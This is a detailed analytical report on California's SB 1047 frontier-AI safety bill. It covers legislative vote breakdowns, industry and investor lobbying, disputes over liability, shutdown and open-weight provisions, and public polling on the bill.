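The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, with seven of its 40 members not voting. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on 28 August, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) and an earlier edition, the *Assembly Journal* (2024). The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments the next day by 30 to 9, with one member not voting.

Some accounts give the Assembly vote as 41 to 9, which was the count when the roll closed. Members may add their votes later in the day if the additions do not change the result. According to the journal, seven ayes and seven noes were added this way, making the final count 48 to 16.

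This report uses the official totals, 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Astral Codex Ten gives 49 to 15 and 29 to 9, without a source. One member changing from no to aye would explain the Assembly difference, but the Assembly's journal lists such changes under each bill and lists none under SB 1047. The Senate difference could come from a count taken before a late aye vote, but this is unconfirmed.

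The journal lists names without parties. Plural Policy, a site that tracks state legislatures, shows 62 Democrats and 18 Republicans in an earlier vote of the same Assembly, and one Republican seat was vacant by late August. Sorting the names in the SB 1047 vote by party gives the following result.

| | Aye | No | Present that day, no vote | Absent through illness | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
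| Democrats | 46 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 62 |
| Republicans | 2 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 17 |
| Total | 48 | 16 | 13 | 2 | 79 |

The two Republicans who voted for the bill were Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron. The seven Democrats who voted against it were Jasmeet Bains, Jacqui Irwin, Evan Low, Kevin McCarty, Cottie Petrie-Norris, Luz Rivas and Avelino Valencia. Low represented part of Silicon Valley, and both he and Rivas were running for Congress that autumn.

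Both parties were less united on SB 1047 than on party-line votes the same day. On AB 2525, for example, a bill about state highways, all 60 Democrats present voted aye and 16 of the 17 Republicans voted no. On SB 1047, 14 of the 60 Democrats present, or 23%, withheld their support, and more than a third of the Republicans did not oppose it. Democrats, Wiener's party, still supplied nearly all the ayes.

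Senate votes against SB 1047 rose from one in May to nine in August, even though amendments had weakened the bill in between. Votes for it fell only from 32 to 30, while the number of senators with no recorded vote fell from seven to one. By August the bill was a national story, with well-known companies and several members of Congress against it, and a senator who disliked it had more reason to be seen opposing it. The Senate then had 31 Democrats and nine Republicans, so the final vote may have split almost exactly along party lines, though the totals alone do not show who voted no.

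The August amendments did not win over the bill's opponents in the Senate. If they helped, it was by keeping Democrats from dropping their support, and a roll call cannot show how many would have done so without the amendments.

### How members vote no by saying nothing

Not voting hurts a bill as much as voting no because the bill needs a fixed number of ayes. The California State Assembly's *Senate Second Reading File* (2026) lists "Vote required: 41" beside an ordinary bill. Not voting is also easier to excuse, since the member may have been ill, in a meeting in the corridor or on the telephone.

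Members sometimes choose deliberately to be recorded as "Not Voting". On the day of the SB 1047 vote, they asked at least eleven times to change a recorded aye to "Not Voting", according to the California State Assembly. Two members, Lisa Calderon and Petrie-Norris, did so on SB 450, a housing bill. Both were present and had already voted for it, but they wanted to withdraw their support without opposing the bill.

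Thirteen members answered the morning roll but have no recorded vote on SB 1047. It is usually impossible to tell whether a member failed to vote deliberately or by accident, but the evidence here is unusually good. All thirteen have recorded votes on SB 1187, the bill just before SB 1047, and on AB 2146, the bill just after it. Six of them voted on both of those bills while the roll was open: the Democrats Wendy Carrillo, Corey Jackson and Carlos Villapudua, and the Republicans Phillip Chen, Megan Dahle and Tom Lackey. These six were very probably in or near the chamber when SB 1047 came up.

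The others could have added a vote afterwards, as 14 of their colleagues did on this bill. Several added votes to other bills that same afternoon. Presiding over the SB 1047 vote does not explain why Stephanie Nguyen didn't vote, because she also presided over the vote on SB 984 and voted for it. Only Sabrina Cervantes and Liz Ortega, who were on sick leave, have an obvious innocent explanation for not voting.

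Most of the thirteen members who did not vote therefore probably chose not to, but their reasons are less certain. A Democrat may have disliked the bill but not wanted to offend Wiener, or may have had supporters on both sides and not wanted to disappoint either. For a Republican, not voting could even be a mild favour, because the expected vote was no. The six Republicans who did not vote on SB 1047 included James Gallagher, the party's leader in the Assembly, and Bill Essayli, who described not voting as "a polite 'no'".

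Open opposition from Democrats was rarer than not voting, so it is more informative. CalMatters's long-run averages imply that, on a typical bill, about three of 60 Democrats would not vote and fewer than one would vote no. On SB 1047, seven did not vote and seven voted no. Democrats in the Assembly tend to withhold their votes rather than vote no even on a contested bill. On AB 2347, which gave tenants more time to respond to an eviction case, eight of the Democrats present did not vote, and none voted no.

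Six of the seven Democrats who voted no on SB 1047 did so after the bill had passed. Only Valencia voted against it while the roll was open. Bains and Low had voted in time on the bills taken up just before and after it, which suggests that they could have voted in time on SB 1047 too but chose to wait. A late no puts a member's opposition on record, which pleases the bill's opponents outside the Legislature, without any risk of defeating a colleague's bill.

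Members often vote late in the last week of a session because they are constantly in and out of the chamber, so a late vote is not suspicious in itself. SB 1187 and AB 2146 both passed unanimously, and each had 22 votes added late. Two of the late ayes on SB 1047 came from Buffy Wicks, who chaired the committee that had released the bill, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee. Both also voted late on the bills before and after it, so their timing is not evidence of how strongly they supported SB 1047.

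When the roll closed, the bill had exactly the 41 votes it needed. A presiding officer has little reason to keep a roll open once a bill has enough votes, and other bills that day closed with 42 or 44 before members added more, so the seven ayes added later were probably available if Wiener had needed them. Still, the final vote of 48 to 16 was only seven ayes above the required 41, a narrower margin than the three-to-one ratio suggests.

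### Conviction or cheap votes

These results can be read as a sign that most legislators wanted the law. They had almost seven months to examine it, in six committees and on the floor of both houses. By the end, members of Congress from their own party and some of the state's richest companies were asking them to stop it. A Democrat who was indifferent to AI could have withheld a vote, as the silent members did, with little risk, but 46 Democrats voted.

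The other reading is that the votes carried little political risk, as Kousser's remark about leaving it to the governor to kill a bill suggests. Newsom had not said what he would do. A legislator could vote for the bill to please its supporters and stay on good terms with Wiener, and leave the governor to deal with the technology companies. If Newsom signed it, the legislator had helped pass a popular law, and if he vetoed it, the companies had what they wanted and little reason to resent the legislator's vote.

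The 14 Democrats who withheld their votes are evidence against the simplest version of the second interpretation. If supporting the bill had carried no political risk, nearly a quarter of the party's members present would have had no reason to avoid it, when every one of them had voted for the highway bill. Some members evidently saw a risk, but it need not have been the same for everyone. A legislator with few technology jobs in the district and no plans for higher office could vote aye without risk, and that vote would look the same as one cast from conviction.

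On the Assembly floor, the bill's presentation, any debate and the vote together took no more than 15 minutes, according to the times recorded in the journal. Steve Bennett, a Democrat, presented it, since a senator's bill needs an Assembly member to do so. Fifteen minutes is short for a law that would have been the first of its kind in the country, and is some evidence that most members were not deeply engaged. However, they had dozens of other bills to get through that day, and most had probably decided beforehand.

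The amendments also suggest that legislators, or at least those who controlled the bill's progress, had limited commitment to it. They could have insisted on a new regulator, but the bill came out of the Appropriations Committee without one, and without most of the penalties that could have applied before a disaster. The Legislature voted for the August text, so its vote is not evidence that the February version would have passed.

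The bill would have failed in the Assembly if eight of its 48 supporters, or one in six, had not voted. In the Senate, it would have failed without ten of its 30 supporters, or one in three. If that many supporters in either chamber were relying on Newsom to stop the bill, that chamber would not have passed it if its own vote had been final. Proportions of that size are plausible, and the vote counts can't rule them out.

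## How companies, investors and open-source groups fought the bill

SB 1047's opponents were the largest AI developers, the investors who back smaller ones, business associations, and people who build or study open-weight models. The large developers would have had to comply with the bill, as would a few of the investors' companies, but the investors ran the louder campaign.

### The large developers

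Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). Meta, which gives away the weights of its Llama models, had a more specific objection. Users had downloaded the models more than 300 million times, and in June Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote to Wiener that the bill would discourage such releases. Meta argued that developers would fear being held responsible for everything other people did with their code.

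OpenAI waited until 21 August, a week before the Assembly vote, to object to the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, sent Wiener a letter and copied Newsom (OpenAI, 2024). Kwon endorsed the bill's aim but argued that only the federal government should regulate frontier models. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". This was nearly right, since Kwon mentioned the safety protocols and the Board of Frontier Models only to say that such work belonged to the federal government. In a letter of the same date, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, so Newsom heard from two leading San Francisco developers at once, one leaning against the bill and the other for it.

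The large companies said little about the whistleblower protections, even in long letters to lawmakers, and Google declined to comment on them when Local News Matters asked. The Assembly's privacy committee had recommended stronger protections in June, soon after current and former employees of OpenAI and Google publicly asked for them. Vox had reported that OpenAI made departing staff sign non-disparagement agreements or risk losing stock options. The companies' silence is weak evidence that they accepted the protections, because a company that attacked them then would have looked as if it had something to hide.

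### The investors' campaign

Andreessen Horowitz is a venture capital firm that managed more than $35 billion and had stakes in nearly 100 AI developers. Anjney Midha, one of its partners, attacked the bill on the firm's podcast in June. According to Pluribus News, he warned of "a huge butterfly effect" on innovation far beyond California. In its write-up, *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha*, the firm promised to tell listeners what they could do about the bill.

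The start-up incubator Y Combinator also organised a letter in June, which more than 130 founders signed, though Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024) counts more than 140. California had a deficit and relied heavily on taxing capital gains, so opponents also argued that losing even a few successful start-ups could hurt the state's budget.

Wiener answered both firms in a letter on 1 July. He accused them of "highly inflammatory distortions" and complained that neither had sent him a detailed proposal, although he had approached Y Combinator in 2023 (Wiener, 2024). Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, replied on 2 August. He contested Wiener's claims under seven headings but offered no alternative wording (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). Anthropic, by contrast, had sent specific requests and obtained several of them. The August amendments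 also met some of Ramaswamy's objections, but his firm still opposed the bill, so probably no concession on offer that summer would have won it over.

Some opponents attacked the supporters' motives. Fortune (2024) reported that Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, dismissed a list of the bill's backers with the words "EA just doing EA things." EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, part of which focuses on preventing human extinction. The remark had some basis, since Open Philanthropy, a funder closely tied to the movement, supported the Center for AI Safety, but it did not address anything in the bill. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice told Fortune that he had not expected such a massive counter-offensive.

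### Li's article and the letters that followed

Prominent AI researchers disagreed about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, supported it. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief scientist, opposed it. The most influential academic opponent was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whom journalists often call the "godmother of AI".

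On 6 August, Li (2024), in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, argued that the bill would punish developers for other people's misuse, severely damage open-source work and deprive universities of models to study. The California Chamber of Commerce promoted the article on 7 August in *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*. The same day, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Wiener, saying that she rarely contacted the state legislature about its bills (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

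Eight members of Congress then urged Newsom to veto the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, whose district is in San Francisco, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed", and Fortune reported that she and her colleagues sided with Li. Kwon's letter quoted Lofgren and cited Pelosi. On 22 August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also cited Lofgren when it asked Newsom for a veto. The journalist Garrison Lovely, a fierce critic of the campaign, traced this chain of citations in *Lies and deception* and argued that it lent authority to false claims. The letters confirm that opponents relied on one another, but not that anyone coordinated them. Fewer opponents had checked the bill's text for themselves than the number of eminent names suggests.

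Li had also founded an AI start-up, World Labs. Astral Codex Ten points out that Andreessen Horowitz was one of its backers, and Fortune reported that it had raised $230 million by the time of the veto. Fortune's note about her beneath the August article did not mention the company. Readers who took her for a disinterested academic therefore lacked a relevant fact, though her investors' interests do not refute her argument.

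By mid-June, three business associations had already publicly opposed the bill. They were the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, which derided it as "based on science fiction fantasies". Opponents also published a poll whose wording the bill's supporters called biased. After the Legislature voted, opponents focused on the governor. On 12 September, the National Venture Capital Association wrote to ask him to veto the bill (NVCA, 2024). Several investors who opposed the bill could also reach him as donors or allies.

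Open-source groups were less hostile in tone. A letter published by Mozilla (2024) on 8 August accepted that safe development was a shared responsibility, but asked the law to divide that responsibility in a "tailored and proportionate" way. These groups wanted different terms for people who give models away, whereas OpenAI wanted the state not to regulate frontier models.

### What the lobbying filings show

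Companies that lobby California's government must report their total spending each quarter, but not how much they spend on each bill. The figures below for Google, Amazon and Meta come from state filings. Those for OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and Anthropic come from federal filings and cover lobbying in Washington, so they cannot be added to the state totals.

| Company | Government lobbied | April to June 2024 | July to September 2024 |
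|---|---|---|---|
| Google | California | about $261,000 (average of first two quarters) | $10.7 million |
| Amazon | California | – | over $918,000 |
| Meta | California | – | nearly $366,000 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Federal | $660,000 | $450,000 |
| OpenAI | Federal | $460,000 | $430,000 |
| Anthropic | Federal | $150,000 | $220,000 |

The state figures are from LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials* (2024) and the federal ones are from Axios (2024). Google's total was the largest quarterly total for any organisation in a decade, but most of it was not spent on SB 1047. CalMatters found that Google paid $9.75 million to two associations, one representing the computer and communications industry and the other California taxpayers. Together, the associations spent $9.7 million on advertising campaigns against two bills that would have made technology companies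 help pay for journalism.

That leaves about $1 million for Google's other lobbying in the state, and it reported lobbying on more than 30 bills, so it probably spent well under a tenth of the headline figure on SB 1047. Wiener told LAist that Google's effort against his bill inside the Capitol "was not a tidal wave of activity" and that the company was more active on social media.

Google also gave $107,500 to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor on 13 September. The Legislature had already voted, and Newsom was not among the recipients, so these donations cannot explain the votes or the veto. The filings as a whole are poor evidence that the industry bought the outcome. They leave out much of what opponents did, since a company's lobbying report doesn't have to include a podcast, a magazine article or a phone call from a member of Congress.

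### Liability for other people's misuse

Y Combinator argued in its letter that people who abuse a model should be held responsible for the abuse, because its developer cannot predict every use. Li made a similar argument. Neither mentioned that the bill's duty covered only critical harm, and that a developer would have broken the law by taking an unreasonable risk, not simply because somebody misused its model.

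The spring drafts did have a muddled clause, the "limited duty exemption", which spared developers most duties if they judged a model safe before training it. In a June letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024), a coalition of think tanks and individuals said the clause would make developers guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. The California Chamber of Commerce called it a "perpetual catch-22", since developers have to train a model before they can test it.

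The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) agreed that the exemption put developers in an impossible position, and removed it in its 18 June amendments. The critics were right that the exemption did not work, but they exaggerated its effect, because a developer that could not claim the exemption could still train the model if it accepted the bill's other duties. The bill also did not demand a guarantee. A marked-up spring draft from the California Legislature shows the test changing from whether a developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability to whether it could give "reasonable assurance".

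The committee's analysts favoured the bill but also saw a harder problem in its rule on fine-tuned models. The original developer remained responsible for a fine-tuned copy of its model until someone else had used 3 × 10^25 operations to modify it, nearly a third of the computing that made the original a covered model. Much less fine-tuning can change how a model behaves. OpenAI said that changes begin after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. Leaked figures cited by the analysts suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. The analysts doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against every modification below the threshold. They proposed letting the state change the threshold from 2027, and the final text still set it at 3 × 10^25.

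Wiener's main answer was that victims could already sue a developer under existing law. Kohler and Klaus (2024) broadly agreed in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. Ramaswamy replied that this liability was limited in practice, because software usually comes with a contract, and courts tend not to allow negligence claims for purely financial losses that a contract covers. That is a fair point about a business whose software fails, but it is much less relevant to a bioweapon or an attack on a power grid, where most victims would be physically harmed and would have no contract with the developer.

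Wiener overstated his case too. He wrote on 1 July that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed. According to the committee's summary of the bill two weeks earlier, an imminent threat to public safety was enough for a court order, and civil penalties did not depend on harm. His description of the penalties became roughly accurate only with the August amendments.

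A little-noticed provision strengthened the objection for open-weight developers. The final text voided any contract term that shifted liability under the bill to someone else in exchange for using a developer's products, so Meta could not have released a covered model under a licence that made its users liable. However, the text excluded harm from a model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to the software's ability to cause that harm. The objection was therefore wrong if it meant that liability was unlimited, but every amended version of the bill kept the original developer responsible for cheap modifications to its model.

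### A kill switch for released weights

The 5 June draft defined a full shutdown as stopping every copy of a model on computers held by its original developer "or a person that operates a computing cluster". On a plain reading, that included a copy that a start-up had downloaded and was running in a commercial data centre. The draft made an exception for some licences, apparently to protect open releases, but the California Chamber of Commerce called its wording "unnecessarily difficult to interpret". Wiener said he had never meant to include copies like the start-up's, but open-source developers had good reason to worry about that draft.

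The June amendments rewrote the definition to cover the training of a covered model, the covered model itself, and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". Ramaswamy noticed that "controlled by a developer" applied only to the derivatives, and concluded that developers would still need a kill switch for covered models they no longer controlled. He had found a drafting error, but his conclusion did not hold for downloaded models, because under the bill even an unmodified copy was a derivative. The requirement therefore did not cover copies on other people's computers. The August amendments corrected the error by adding "controlled by a developer" to the covered model as well.

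Li's article appeared seven weeks after the June amendments. She wrote that programmers would hesitate to build on open models for fear that "the programs they download and build on will be deleted". By then the shutdown rule did not cover those programs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who supported the bill, made this point in an open reply, *Dear Fei-Fei*. In August, supporters circulated an *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which explained that developers had no duty to shut down released weights outside their control.

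A start-up that used a closed model on the developer's servers risked losing access if a court ordered a shutdown, as Ramaswamy warned. But a company that had downloaded open weights could have kept running them, so the shutdown rule gave businesses a reason to prefer open models.

### Prison for developers

Y Combinator claimed in its letter that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". This was false under every version of the bill, because the perjury clause in the drafts before August punished only deliberate lies. Andreessen Horowitz was closer to the text when it warned on its podcast page that "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" could send a developer to jail, but it did not mention that the misrepresentation had to be deliberate.

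Ramaswamy made a better argument, that executives would have to swear to how much harm a model might reasonably cause and how likely their precautions were to fail. Those are judgements about the future, and an executive might fear that a prosecutor would later call an optimistic one a lie. He also predicted that lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates useless. He cited research on financial disclosure in which more information led analysts to make worse decisions.

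The August amendments removed the criminal penalty for false statements, so nobody writing to Newsom in September could fairly cite the threat of prison. Developers would still have to file an annual statement assessing possible harms and the chance that precautions would fail, so Ramaswamy's complaint about defensive paperwork still applied.

### Harm to start-ups

Start-ups had good reason to worry until June, when Wiener added the $100 million minimum for the cost of the computing used to train a single model. Ramaswamy called the figure "largely meaningless" because several of his firm's companies had raised more than that from investors. But a start-up that raised $150 million and spent it on salaries, offices and several smaller models would have stayed well below the minimum.

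He also wrote that Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing, made it a "virtual certainty" that the bill would soon cover many start-ups. With a minimum set in dollars, cheaper computing has the opposite effect, because the cost of training a model of a given size can fall below the minimum. More companies would be covered only if their spending on single training runs grew faster than inflation.

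Ramaswamy was right that the bill had no dollar minimum for fine-tuning on 2 August. If a dollar bought 10^18 operations, reaching the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost $30 million, but that cost could have fallen without limit. The August amendments fixed this by adding the $10 million minimum. But his evidence that the threshold was already low was mistaken. He counted three existing models above it (Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4), using figures for training from scratch, whereas the threshold applied to additional training of a model that was already covered.

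The letter also said that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. Under the bill's definition at the time, a developer was someone who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one above the threshold, so a start-up that made smaller changes would not have had a developer's duties.

The warning that start-ups would leave California also had a weak basis. Y Combinator wrote that companies elsewhere would be free of the burden. Wiener answered that the bill, like California's privacy law, applied to anyone doing business in the state, and recalled similar warnings before the privacy law passed in 2018. Ramaswamy correctly pointed out that the bill never said it was limited to companies doing business in California. He argued that courts would therefore presume it did not apply outside the state, and also that it placed an unconstitutional burden on interstate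 commerce. These two arguments are in tension, because a law that does not apply outside the state burdens interstate commerce less.

His better evidence was that Apple and Meta had recently withheld AI products from the European Union because of its rules. That suggests a company might keep a model from Californians, which is a different risk from moving its offices to Texas.

The strongest objection on behalf of start-ups was that the bill could hurt them indirectly. Many small companies build on free models because they cannot afford to train their own. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill would deter them from using open models to compete with larger firms. If Meta stopped releasing its best models, these companies would lose a valuable resource even though the bill imposed no duties on them, and no change to the thresholds for start-ups could prevent that.

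### Whether a state should act at all

OpenAI's objection applied to any version of the bill. Kwon argued that the federal government has the expertise on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and that states would compete with it for the few people who understand both those weapons and AI. He also feared a patchwork of state laws. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature and said it would duplicate federal work.

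The argument for federal regulation is sensible in principle, because a model trained in California can do harm anywhere and a state attorney general has no intelligence service. But opponents were comparing the bill with a federal law that did not exist. Kwon listed three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. As he described them, they would respectively establish the federal AI Safety Institute in law, widen access to research computing, and strengthen AI education. None of these purposes involves making a company test a model. The White House commitments were voluntary, and in July the Republican Party had promised in its platform to repeal Biden's executive order.

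The bill also did not apply where federal law preempted it or where it strictly conflicted with a federal contract, and it required developers to consider guidance from the federal institute. A company that wanted one national rule could have accepted the bill as a stopgap, while a company that wanted no binding rule yet could respectably oppose any state's bill by asking for federal action. Kwon's letter is consistent with either motive, but OpenAI's earlier lobbying in Europe is some evidence for the second. There, the company asked for lighter duties while publicly calling for regulation.

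### Llama 3.1 and its successors

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, then its largest open-weight model, in July 2024. The model's size and the amount of data used to train it are enough to work out whether the bill would have covered it. Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Roughly two are used to calculate the model's prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens.

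6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

Training Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, 38% of the bill's 10^26 threshold, so the bill would not have covered the model. At 10^18 operations per dollar, the computing would have cost about $38 million, also well below the bill's minimum. Anyone could have kept downloading and modifying Llama 3.1 and selling products based on it.

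A successor to Llama 3.1 with 1.63 times as many parameters, trained on 1.63 times as many tokens, would have needed just over 10^26 operations, enough to pass the bill's computing threshold. Ramaswamy cited an estimate that the computing used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer at Llama 3.1's level would pass the threshold in a little over eight months. The bill would cover the new model only if training also cost more than $100 million, a plausible sum for a company of Meta's size.

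Meta would then have faced the same legal duties as OpenAI or Google, but would have found them harder to meet. A company that keeps its weights private can watch how customers use a model, block those who misuse it and repair a safeguard that fails, but Meta can do none of these things once it publishes weights. The bill's definition of a modification included "removing safeguards", so Meta would have had to consider before release how dangerous the model would be without them, because neither a later software update nor a licence clause could have corrected a mistake.

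According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener responded that the bill encouraged developers to reduce risks early without unduly burdening open development, and that the $10 million fine-tuning minimum and the limits on shutdown reflected the open-source community's concerns. He also pointed to an advisory committee on open-source AI that the bill would create. Ramaswamy objected that courts often treat official guidelines as a measure of what is reasonable, so voluntary advice could become another obligation. Under the final text, developers were to consider the state's guidance, which partly supports his objection.

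Supporters could reply that this extra difficulty was the purpose of the bill. If people could strip a model's safeguards and use it to make a biological weapon, Meta ought not to release it. If testing showed that the model added little to what they could find elsewhere, Meta could release it and defend the decision. The disagreement is over whether such tests are reliable enough for the bill to have stopped only dangerous releases. If they aren't, a cautious legal department might have kept harmless models private too, because the company would bear the liability for a release while outsiders enjoyed much of the benefit.

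Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Three of the six best open models already came from China, according to a ranking method he had helped devise. That supports his concern about competition, but also shows that Chinese developers were already catching up without SB 1047.

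Universities were in a similar position to start-ups. Li acknowledged that academic models were below the threshold but worried about what would happen if universities had more money for training. Her stronger point was that students need good open models to study. She also called for public investment in academic AI but didn't mention that the bill included a plan for a public computing cluster.

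### Whether the large companies wanted the bill

Some opponents said that the bill would let a few rich companies shut out their rivals, a form of what economists call regulatory capture. The evidence suggests that such companies were not behind SB 1047. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it, and its sponsors were non-profit groups. The bill also exempted any company that spent less than $100 million on training a model, whereas a large developer trying to burden smaller competitors would have wanted a low threshold or none.

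The industry split over the bill. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, supported it, and Anthropic helped shape it. Musk had signed a public letter in March 2023, before the bill existed, calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and xAI would have had to obey the bill's rules once it trained a large enough model. Both facts count against reading his support as self-interest, although a newer company may gain from rules that slow the leaders, and xAI's adviser Dan Hendrycks ran one of the sponsoring groups. Anthropic's requests mostly reduced what the state could demand of every covered developer, including its competitors.

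The claim is more plausible as a prediction about the bill's effects, because a law can help large companies that never asked for it. Suppose complying with the bill cost $5 million per model. That would add 5% to a $100 million training run but only 0.5% to a $1 billion run, so the burden would be proportionally greatest for the smallest developers the bill covered. The bill would also have made publishing weights riskier than selling access to a private model, which would have favoured OpenAI over Meta. OpenAI still opposed the bill, and probably expected to lose more from it than it would gain from Meta's difficulties.

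## What Californians told pollsters

Pollsters asked about SB 1047 at least eight times between May and September 2024. Groups that favoured the bill paid for or ran six of these polls, the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, paid for one, and researchers at three universities ran one. Support ranged from 28% to 78%, a gap far too wide to come from sampling error.

| Dates in 2024 | Sponsor | Sample | What respondents read | Support | Oppose |
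|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–22 May | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 800 likely voters | Safety duties, no objections | 77% | – |
| 9 July | AIPI | 1,000 Californians | Arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| 4–5 August | AIPI | 1,000 voters | Arguments from both sides | 65% | 25% |
| 9–12 August | California Chamber of Commerce | 1,005 likely voters | Objections only | 28% | 46% |
| August | AIPI | – | Arguments from both sides | 70% | – |
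| 11–13 September | Economic Security Project Action | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | Safety duties, no objections | 78% | 12% |
| 13–14 September | AIPI, with Dean Ball | 1,018 likely voters | A text agreed between a supporter and an opponent | 62% | 25% |
| 12–25 September | Cal State Long Beach, with USC | 1,685 likely voters | A requirement to adopt safety measures | 57% | 15% |

### Descriptions without objections

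The Center for AI Safety Action Fund commissioned the May poll, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). Respondents read that companies building the most powerful AI systems would have to test them for safety before release. If a test showed that a system could be used to cause a catastrophe, the company would have to add reasonable safeguards, and the attorney general could hold it accountable if it did not. The description included no objections to the proposal, and 77% of respondents were in favour.

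Economic Security Project Action, which called itself a sponsor of the bill, used almost the same wording in a national YouGov poll in September. In that poll, *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), which Brice cited, 78% of respondents supported the bill.

The two results differ by one point, although one poll sampled Californians and the other was national, and four months of public argument separated them. Republican support was 73% in May and 71% in September. Respondents were probably reacting to the description they had just read, and few people object to testing dangerous products.

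YouGov then asked whether Newsom should sign the bill or reject it, without offering "not sure" as an answer. Eighty percent wanted him to sign it, and Economic Security Project Action used that figure in its headline, *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). The other 20% wanted him to reject it. In the first question, 12% had opposed the bill and 10% had been unsure, so most of the undecided seem to have favored rejection.

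### The Chamber of Commerce poll

AIPI's respondents read a shorter description and then a case for each side. Supporters warned of cyberattacks and biological weapons. Opponents warned of red tape and companies leaving the state, and said small and open-source developers would suffer most. In AIPI's July *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), 59% supported the bill and 20% opposed it. In AIPI's *Poll* of 4 and 5 August, 65% supported it and 25% opposed it.

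Four days later, the firm Bold Decision began interviewing for the Chamber. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reported 28% in favour and 46% against. Just before the question about the bill, respondents read an estimate that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. In the question itself, they read that the bill would create a state agency to determine how AI models could be developed, that small start-ups might pay tens of millions of dollars for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats", and that such rules could drive companies and jobs away. The question did not mention safety, testing or catastrophes.

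The Chamber told Garrison Lovely, who wrote about the poll in The American Prospect, that the question came directly from language in the bill. That was partly true, because during the interviews the bill still contained the Frontier Model Division and a large developer could have faced a fine of that size. But since June the bill had covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which left out small start-ups. The Assembly committee removed the division three days after the interviews ended, yet the Chamber was still promoting the result just before the Assembly voted on 28 August.

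Wiener called the question "over the top" and manipulative, and a Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told Lovely that it was badly biased. The result is close to worthless as a measure of what Californians thought of SB 1047, but it is more useful as a measure of what opponents could achieve if nobody answered them. Support was 28% when voters heard only the opponents' case, compared with 77% in the May poll, when they heard only the supporters' case.

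An opinion article in The Guardian noted that support rose over time, and in AIPI's three polls it went from 59% to 65% to 70%. Between the first two polls, opposition rose almost as much as support, so the bill's lead grew only from 39 points to 40. Mainly, fewer people were unsure, with their share falling from 22% to about 10%.

These samples were also less precise than their size suggests. AIPI gave the July poll a margin of error of 5.2 points. By the formula YouGov uses, the margin for an evenly weighted sample of *n* people is about 1/√*n*, so a sample of about 370 people would have the same margin. The July poll's margin was presumably this large because AIPI had to weight some respondents much more heavily than others to make the sample resemble the state.

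Wiener's press release on the floor vote, published by the California State Senate, said technology workers were even more likely than the general public to support the bill. In July, 64% of them supported it, compared with 58% of everyone else, a difference well within the margin of error for such a small group. AIPI's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* also reports that 70% of them supported compulsory testing, but the detailed tables from AIPI (2024) show 60% in favor and 23% against. The 70% figure comes from a different question, about emergency shutdown.

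### The wording both sides agreed

In September, AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, wrote a questionnaire with Dean Ball, the policy writer who opposed the bill. Astral Codex Ten calls this an adversarial collaboration, meaning a study designed jointly by people who disagree so that neither side can reject the method afterwards.

The poll's main question listed safety protocols, audits and certificates of compliance, and mentioned a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. Respondents then read the opponents' argument that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source developers, followed by the supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reported that 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it, with support at 68% among Democrats and 53% among Republicans.

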